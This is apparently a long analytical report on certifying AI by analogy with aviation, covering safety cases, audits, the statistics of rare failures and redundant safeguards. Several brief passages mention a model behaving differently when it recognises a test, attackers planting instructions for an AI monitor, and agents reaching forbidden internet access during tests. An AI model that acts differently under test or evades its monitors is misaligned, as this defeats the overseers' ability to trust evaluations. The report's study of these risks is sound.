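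During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. On flights in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing employees had done much of the reviewing. American law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's staff to make findings on its behalf, because the FAA has too few engineers to check everything and the manufacturer's know the aircraft best. The manufacturer's engineers also depend on it for their jobs. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure. An article in Communications of the ACM calls the arrangement self-certification and blames it for MCAS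 being treated as not safety-critical.

Regulators probably can't avoid delegation when certifying complicated machines, and the pressure to use it is growing again. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a bill in Congress that would make the FAA publish expected timelines for certifying air taxis and guidance on delegating the work. The MAX suggests that a regulator should classify the hazards itself, because every later step depends on that classification and it takes far fewer people than checking thousands of test results.

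### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Engineers might require that a camera system for helping pilots in haze detect a runway from three miles away. In ordinary software, they could point to the lines of code that do this, but a neural network has only weights, set by training on thousands of pictures, and no particular weight is responsible for detecting runways.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe how the usual certification checks fail for neural networks. Coverage tests are supposed to expose code that no test has run, but every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single picture can produce a score of 100 per cent. Similar pictures get similar answers, but nobody wrote down the rule behind those answers, so nobody can check the rule against the requirement or easily predict how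 the network will respond to an unusual picture.

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which applies the old discipline to the data and the training. For the runway camera it would go roughly like this:

1. The developer states the operating domain: which kinds of runway, in what weather and light, from what heights.
2. It collects pictures that cover that domain, checks their labels, and keeps the test pictures apart from the training pictures.
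3. It trains the network and records enough to trace the finished model back to its data and settings.
4. It tests the network on new pictures and estimates how much worse it might do on others it has never seen.
5. It freezes the network, moves it to the aircraft's computer and shows that it still behaves the same way.
6. It monitors performance in service and keeps records for investigators.

Step two is the hardest to be sure of, because a missing kind of picture, such as a runway half covered by snow, won't show up in the paperwork unless someone thought to list it. A missing line of code is easier to notice because it leaves a requirement with no code linked to it.

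People in aviation disagree about how well they need to understand the network itself. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work. EASA asks for an explanation that suits the user and the risk. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects other safety measures to compensate where engineers can't fully explain a model. Requiring complete understanding would rule out nearly every large network, so only EASA's position would let a regulator approve any of them soon.

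### How far aviation has got

EASA proposed its first rules on AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Ten months later, it had still not replied to the public comments on them (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles but no detailed rules. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint technical standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and planned to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The publication date is now 31 December 2026, and the document is still listed as a draft (EUROCAE, *WG-114*).

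| Document | Status in late 2026 | Uses it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules | Comments closed in March; a second proposal will apply the rules to each area of aviation | Systems that assist or work with people, with a cap on how serious a failure could be, and no learning in service |
| EASA's third concept paper | Draft guidance; comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and advanced automation |
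| FAA roadmap | A strategy the FAA revises as it learns | Case by case, starting with low-risk functions and frozen models |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard | Draft | Frozen models that learned from labelled examples, up to level C |

The FAA learns from real applications. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, proposed a small neural network that suggests the best cruising altitude, replacing a calculation that needs far more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is classified as level D. Collins described the network and its operating conditions to the FAA, along with the training data and test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA made no allowance for the network being a small part of a larger system.

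According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is also concerned that the draft standard focuses on how developers build a model rather than on the finished model. The agency wants applicants to measure properties such as the model's expected error and how much its output shifts when the input changes slightly. This matters for AI in general because a developer can follow a careful process and still end up with a model that misbehaves.

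None of these documents would allow a network to be used where its failure could kill people. EASA's initial limits exclude levels A and B, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for them. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA's roadmap projects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA's gives no dates. A frontier chatbot would not qualify for assessment under the draft standard, because its developers use reinforcement learning, which the first edition does not cover, and nobody has defined its operating domain.

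### Certificates that attracted the wrong applicants

Commercial certificates have a much worse record than aviation certificates. In the 2000s a website could pay TRUSTe to review its privacy practices and then display TRUSTe's seal. The economist Benjamin Edelman checked certified and uncertified sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for harmful downloads and junk email. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), he reported that 5.4 per cent of certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of uncertified sites.

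TRUSTe's seal attracted dubious sites rather than making them worse. These sites had the most to gain from a seal, whereas a famous shop gains little because customers already trust it. TRUSTe's review was light enough for both to pass. SiteAdvisor's tests covered different faults from TRUSTe's privacy review, but customers were unlikely to make that distinction. Sites certified under the Better Business Bureau's stricter scheme were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it had promised.

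Accurate certificates can also mislead. The padlock in a web browser means the connection is encrypted, but many people read it as a sign of an honest site. By the end of 2020, more than four in five phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had the padlock. A certificate can also go out of date quickly. Assessors found the retailer Target compliant with the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Within three months, thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers from its systems.

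Aviation avoids the selection problem because certification is compulsory. A voluntary AI certificate would need a test hard enough that careless developers fail it, and a certifier willing to lose those developers' business.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to compulsory certification for AI. Before selling a high-risk system such as recruitment software, a provider must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, arrange human oversight and test its accuracy. The provider then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical appliances.

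For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system. An outside body assesses some biometric systems and AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Self-assessment still creates legal duties, and regulators can inspect the provider's file later. But a CE mark on recruitment software does not show that an independent examiner has tested it.

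The Act originally applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late. In aviation, EASA instead turns the Act's requirements into its own rules. General-purpose models don't go through conformity assessment. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but no model needs approval before release.

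### Safety cases, and the Nimrod

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer makes a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, rather than meeting a fixed list of objectives. The developer also states the argument's assumptions, so that readers can see which ones, if false, would make it fail. This approach suits AI because nobody yet knows what a complete list of objectives would contain. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests four lines of argument: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

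The best-known criticism of safety cases followed the loss of a military aircraft. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the company had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer. An outside adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly. Nearly everyone involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades must be safe, so they treated the document as a formality.

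Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "risk cases", so that people would look for danger rather than reassurance. Official British guidance defines a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument. Holloway and Graydon drop those adjectives from their definition, because a reviewer may find that a particular safety case is none of these.

An AI developer that writes its own safety case has the same temptation, since it wants to release the model. A written case might still have helped OpenAI in 2026. Its hacking tests depended on the assumption that the agents had no open internet access. If someone had been responsible for keeping a list of such assumptions, they would have crossed this one out in May, when one team saw the forbidden access. The benefit comes from maintaining the document after approval, which the Nimrod's owners neglected to do.

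### Auditing a whole company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts check developers' safety claims using confidential information. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it, as in the July break-in, which began during internal use.

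The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they deserve:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak about one system. Brundage and colleagues want this as the minimum for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information and a wider view of the company. They set it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
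- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** take progressively less on trust. At the top, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

These levels resemble aviation's, but DO-178C sets the level by the severity of a failure, so a maker can't choose level D for the flight controls to avoid the expense of level A. Brundage and colleagues tie their recommendations mainly to how advanced the developer is, and concede that choosing the right level is complex. A regulator would need some equivalent of the hazard table before it could use the scheme to decide what a given model must pass. AI companies' own safety levels, which set precautions by what a model can do, might be a starting point.

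Payment is another weak point. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them or buy their services. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would also create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditors. TRUSTe had no overseer that could take away its business. Several contributors to Brundage and colleagues' paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they would probably gain from more auditing, though they also know how it is done.

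### Evaluators inside the building

Two developers have since given evaluators access for longer than a single inquiry. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

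Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Both groups can notice things that nobody would have thought to put in a report. But bank examiners work for the government, and the bank can't end the arrangement, whereas METR still depends on an invitation and has no power to stop a release.

The Boeing reviewers could make findings on the FAA's behalf but were paid by Boeing, whereas embedded AI evaluators have outside employers but no regulatory authority. An embedded evaluator with both an outside employer and a regulator's authority would avoid both weaknesses, but no country has yet created such a role for frontier AI. Until one does, evaluators' influence will come mainly from publishing their findings, so the wording of the redaction and delay clauses matters a good deal.

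### What should the certificate cover?

A certificate for a model alone would be the easiest kind to issue, but it would be the hardest to interpret because a general-purpose model has no single use to judge it against. At most, the certificate could list specific findings, such as how long a skilled team took to break the model's safeguards.

Certifying a use is closer to what aviation does. A hospital could ask for evidence that a model drafts discharge letters accurately, for adult patients, with a doctor checking each one. EASA (2026) offers a rule for the software tools that aviation companies use. A tool may need no approval if people fully and independently verify its output, but if they rely on the output without checking it, the evidence must match the risk. The hospital's certificate would then lapse if its doctors stopped reading the letters, even if the model had not changed.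 EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so somebody would have to check that the doctors read the letters.

Neither kind of certificate covers a developer's internal tests, which involve no customer, so those tests require company audits. Aviation already combines all three approaches. The FAA certifies the design of an aircraft, the factory that builds it and the airline that flies it, because a good design doesn't protect passengers if the mechanics are careless. A company audit can examine security, staffing and how managers handle warnings, but it can't establish that the company's next model will behave safely.

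Model updates are the biggest practical obstacle to certification. If an audit takes three months and the developer changes the model every six weeks, the report will describe a model the developer has already replaced twice. Aviation's proposed rules would freeze the network and treat each update as a controlled change, with an analysis of which evidence needs redoing. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes the provider planned and documented in the first assessment. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to every finding and withdraw the finding automatically when a condition no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, review major releases as they happen and leave small changes to automatic monitoring.

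A customer can also keep using the certified version while reviewers examine the new one. Airlines do this for years with aircraft designs. With software, however, the customer also keeps every flaw that researchers report during the review, and attackers will already know about some of them. Aviation regulators handle urgent faults with airworthiness directives, which require owners to make a specified repair by a deadline. An AI regulator would need something faster, perhaps provisional approval of security fixes within days, followed by a full review. The regulator would also have to check that the fix had not altered something else, which is harder for a retrained network than for a replaced mechanical part.

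## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could run enough tests to confirm a rate that low, so regulators judge software by the work that went into developing it. Some claims people would like to make about AI models are hard to confirm by testing for the same reason.

### What a clean run proves

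Suppose a tester runs a system n times and it never fails. The tester may simply have been lucky, so the true failure rate, p, may be above zero. If the trials are independent, meaning that one result tells you nothing about the next, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper limit. A system with a higher failure rate would pass all n trials less than one time in twenty. For large n the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the formula gives 2.95 per cent and 3/n gives 3 per cent.

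Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to tests of whether AI models give harmful answers. If a model gives none in 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test, the limit is about one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed, it is one in 701. Tests of this size can detect common faults but often miss rare ones. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 100 would pass a 520-prompt test only 0.5 per cent of the time, but one that misbehaves on one in 1,000 would pass 59 per cent of the time.

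A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Strictly speaking, the count starts again from zero after every repair or update, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

### A billion flight hours

To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours, an aircraft would need to fly about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years of flying day and night. Even all the world's airlines together would need about 40 years at 2025's rate of 38 million scheduled flights a year, assuming that flights average two hours and that every aircraft runs the same software, unchanged, the whole time.

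In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered ways to reduce the testing needed. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program had failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They estimated that the program would need 23 repairs and that finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. Another idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, the calculated failure rate is tiny, but confirming that they do takes at least as much testing as confirming the original claim.

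Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly found, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that even testing, backup systems and good engineering practice combined would often fall several powers of ten short of the reliability some real systems required.

Aviation also relies on other evidence. For parts that wear out, engineers can measure modest failure rates and multiply them. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours and share nothing, not even a power supply, both should fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. For software, regulators rely instead on the certification process and the rule against single failures. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler also call for mathematical proof, which is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind.

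Littlewood and Strigini criticize this approach in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) for demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that can't establish one. They would rather regulators admitted that their confidence was limited, refused the system, or openly set an easier target for its early years. Instead, some targets have become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, while the limit for a later design was once in a billion.

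### A million conversations

To claim that its chatbot gives a harmful answer no more than once in a million conversations, a developer needs about 3 million trials that represent real use and produce no harmful answers. This is practical because the developer can run thousands of conversations at once. Test speed matters a lot. By Butler and Finelli's calculations, a system that receives one input a month but takes only a tenth of a second to test could in theory meet their target after 16 days of testing.

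Developers also have to judge the 3 million answers, and they usually use another model to do it. If that model misses half of the harmful answers, 3 million apparently clean trials only support an upper limit of two in a million on the rate of harmful answers. Littlewood and Strigini gave a similar warning about ordinary software in 2011. Once computers make long tests easy to run, doubts about whatever checks the answers matter more than the number of tests.

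A service with a billion conversations a day could meet a limit of one harmful answer per million conversations and still give up to 1,000 harmful answers daily. To claim no more than one a day, the developer would need 3 billion trials without a harmful answer, the same as the number of hours needed for the airliner.

### A hundred versions of one question

A set of 3 million test prompts is unlikely to contain 3 million different ideas. Suppose people write 30,000 prompts and software turns each into 100 variants by changing names and wording. A model that handles one variant safely will probably handle many of the others, so the trials are not independent. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. To estimate how many independent trials the set is worth, they divide its size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ,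 where m is the number of variants in each group. With a correlation of 0.5, the calculation is:

3,000,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 3,000,000 ÷ 50.5 ≈ 59,000

The developer can therefore claim a limit of about one in 20,000, rather than one in a million. Adding variants would hardly help, since even 1,000 per prompt would be equivalent to slightly fewer than 60,000 independent trials. Writing new prompts would help much more. Kaur cautions that the division is only an approximation and recommends modelling the groups directly. Outsiders can seldom do either calculation, because none of the nine public frontier-model reports Kaur examined gave the information needed.

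### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how consistently current models answer easy questions. They collected 136 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and wrote three close variants of each. They put every version to 18 models six times. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. A stricter score required four correct answers in a row on each of the four versions of a question, or 16 in total. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent on that score, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4 per cent.

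These results also show that errors cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try. If its 16 answers to each prompt had been independent, it would have got all of them right only about 70 per cent of the time. It did much better because it usually got a prompt either right every time or wrong every time, so repeating a prompt revealed little. Repetition matters more for less consistent models. For one small model, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single safety test disagreed with the majority of 20 tests on about 7.5 per cent of prompts.

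The Google researchers learned more from testing variants of a question than from repeating the same one. Among the top 12 models, the correlation between versions of a question was only 0.09 to 0.20. At that level, the developer's 3 million tests would be equivalent to between 144,000 and 303,000 independent ones. That is an improvement on 59,000, but still at least ten times too few.

The exam doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because its authors chose questions that earlier models had got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual volunteers working without tools got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, and nobody tested whether they would do so repeatedly.

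### Users who differ from the test

The 3/n limit applies only to conversations like those in the test. Kaur compared two well-known test sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Some of the difference is deliberate because these tests imitate attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

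After release, people also find uses that the testers never considered. Suppose 1 per cent of real conversations are of a type the test didn't include, and the model fails in one of every 1,000 of them. Those failures alone give an overall rate of one in 100,000, ten times the claimed limit, even if the model passed all 3 million tests. Attackers also change their prompts until one works, so a fixed sample can't represent them.

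Unlike an aircraft part, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a possibility Kaur takes seriously. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass 3 million such tests as easily as three, so running more of them would provide no further evidence.

### Estimating failures nobody has seen

An ordinary test may miss a rare failure that still has a measurable chance of happening. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them.

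Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) use these small chances to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. They can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the sentence to appear. They then rank the test prompts by risk and extend the trend among the riskiest ones. The table illustrates the method with invented figures.

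| Prompts at least this risky | Chance of the harmful answer | How the researchers know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The number of zeros in the chance halves at each step, from eight to four, two and one. If p is the chance of the harmful answer, −log(−log p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

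The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and the straight-line trend may not hold beyond the data. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models. They point out that no forecast based only on common prompts can anticipate a rare type if the common ones carry little information about it. They suggest training models so that their rare failures follow the forecast more closely.

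Angell and colleagues use a different method, importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model to make harmful answers common, then correct for the alteration. For example, if the altered copy gives a harmful answer in one try out of ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the original's failure rate is one in 10,000. They could estimate rates of that size from 500 samples. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the risk by several powers of ten, so an estimate for one prompt may not apply to another.

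Importance sampling can also miss failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates can collapse if the altered copy seldom produces some of the original's failures. A related method searches for prompts that trigger a failure. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), this search often finds none for the rarest failures and returns an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for evidence of safety. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without an altered copy, and spend more effort on half-written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

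These methods are most useful for comparing models and finding weak spots. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied small models on school arithmetic problems. On one problem about juggling, 82 per cent of a model's errors came when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers tested error-prone values more often and corrected for that choice, which took up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing. They could also distinguish between models that all scored above 99.9 per cent but had failure rates differing by a factor of up to 2.4. However, their method needs a known range of possible questions to sample from, and nobody has one for what users will ask a chatbot.

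Real use can supply the missing sample. A model that has a billion conversations a day reaches 3 million in less than five minutes. A developer could first release the model to 1 per cent of users and reach that number in about seven hours, with real requests and fewer clues that the model was under test. Someone would still have to grade the conversations, and determined attackers might wait for the full release. A gradual release is reasonable when a few failures would do little harm, but not when a single one could be catastrophic. For failures that are rare and catastrophic, Kaur advises evaluators to stop asking for bigger test sets and require other evidence, which a developer could set out in a safety case.

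## Redundancy and layered safeguards

Redundancy means giving a system more than one way to do a job, so that it still works if one fails. Two ordinary pumps can make a very reliable pair, but only if their failures are independent. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the modern idea to John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave.

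### Spares, different designs and layers

On a fly-by-wire airliner, computers turn the pilots' movements of the controls into electrical commands for the panels on the wings and tail. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers. All three could still stop at once if they shared a power supply. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes the same tripling of electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. FlightGlobal reports that each engine drives two generators dedicated to the flight controls.

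Identical spares protect against parts that break or wear out at different times, but not against a design mistake. On the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight in 1996, the guidance computer and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because their software had produced a number too big for it to handle, and the rocket broke up.

Engineers protect against design mistakes by building redundant channels differently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give the example of the Airbus A310, which used two different programs on separate processors to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If the outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected itself, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. The A310 therefore also had what engineers call defence in depth, successive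 layers of protection that are each meant to deal with what the previous one let through.

| Kind of redundancy | What it protects against | What defeats it | A counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical spares | Broken or worn parts | A design fault, or damage that reaches every copy | Extra servers running the same model |
| Different channels | A mistake in one design | A case that every design handles badly | Two monitors built by different methods |
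| Successive layers | A danger that an earlier barrier missed | One cause that gets through every barrier | Training to refuse, then a filter, then limits on access |

Backups that share their surroundings or maintenance staff can also fail together. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, and they restarted only after the aircraft had glided out of the cloud. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 shared a fault because the same maintenance staff had refitted all their oil lines without the rings that stop leaks. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine.

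### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose two safeguards check requests to a chatbot, and each misses 1 per cent of the harmful ones. If their misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent, of harmful requests will get past both.

Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause, such as a language that neither handles well. That cause alone lets through 0.1 per cent of harmful requests. Each safeguard's other misses, 0.9 per cent of requests, are unrelated and coincide 0.0081 per cent of the time. Together, the safeguards miss about 0.108 per cent, nearly eleven times as much as before. For n safeguards that each miss a share p of cases, with a fraction β of those misses coming from the shared cause, the formula is:

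joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The table applies it to a million harmful requests.

| Safeguards | Requests missed if all misses are unrelated | Requests missed if a tenth share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |

The third safeguard hardly helps because the shared cause makes it fail too. A developer would do better to look for that cause than to add a fourth safeguard.

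A weaker second safeguard can be the better choice if its failures are unrelated to those of the first. If a filter misses 1 per cent of cases, adding another that also misses 1 per cent, but shares half of its misses with the first, lowers the joint miss rate to about 0.5 per cent. Adding a crude check that misses 10 per cent, for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 0.1 per cent.

Extra components also add risks. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster on a flight is 2.8 per cent, and with four it is 3.9 per cent, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the benefit of the spares. Similarly, an AI monitor that reads everything an agent reads can add risk, because an attacker can plant instructions for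 the monitor as well.

### When some cases are harder for everyone

Programs can fail together even if the people who wrote them never met. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provided the mathematics for this. The key idea is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version of a program fails on a given input. The average of θ over all the inputs the program will meet is the mean failure rate, p. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

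chance that both fail = p² + the variance of θ

Independence predicts p² alone. The variance measures how unevenly the difficulty is spread, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two versions of a program each fail on one input in 1,000 on average. If all inputs are equally hard, both versions will fail together on one input in a million. But if the failures are concentrated in the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, where each version fails one time in ten, both will fail together on one input in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often, even though the versions were written independently and each has the same average failure rate as before.

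Having three versions vote would still help here, since the majority would be wrong on only about one in 3,600 inputs. But voting makes an error more likely on any input that more than half of all versions would get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) also give a general condition for when several versions are better than one.

Both figures apply only if inputs arrive at random. An attacker who knew which 1 per cent of inputs were hard would send only those and defeat two versions once in 100 tries.

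### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986. They had 27 students at two American universities each write an anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

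Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in slightly under 1 per cent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared failures involved students from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.

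Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of writing several versions of a program, rejected the result, as did three of his former students. Avizienis blamed a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and argued that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. They found no sign that the UCLA study cited against them had tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had tested this with 20 programs and also found that failures were not independent.

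Knight and Leveson seem to have been right that separately written programs don't fail independently, but voting still helped in their experiment. A single program failed in 0.07 per cent of cases on average, while groups of three failed in 0.004 per cent, about 18 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed about once in a million cases, nearly 40 times less often than they did.

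One of the critics, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make *similar* errors at once, because otherwise they disagree and the system can detect a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is true of an interceptor, but some systems can stop safely. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. An AI agent can also often stop and wait for a person, so two checks that sometimes disagree may be useful even when nobody knows which is right.

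Few projects used N-version programming, because writing several versions of a program costs several times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models write programs cheaply. How well it works will depend partly on whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Models that share mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In results from 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of results, from 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

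Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the 71-model set, after adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often. A developer that buys its monitor from a competitor may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong. A monitor that answers yes or no has only one way to be wrong, so its developer needs to know how often a second monitor fails on the same cases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that is closer to this:

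similarity = (actual agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two monitors are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82 per cent of cases, with both right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. If they instead agree on 91 per cent, the similarity is 0.5, and both are wrong in 5.5 per cent of cases rather than 1 per cent. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model weights most heavily, and how heavily.

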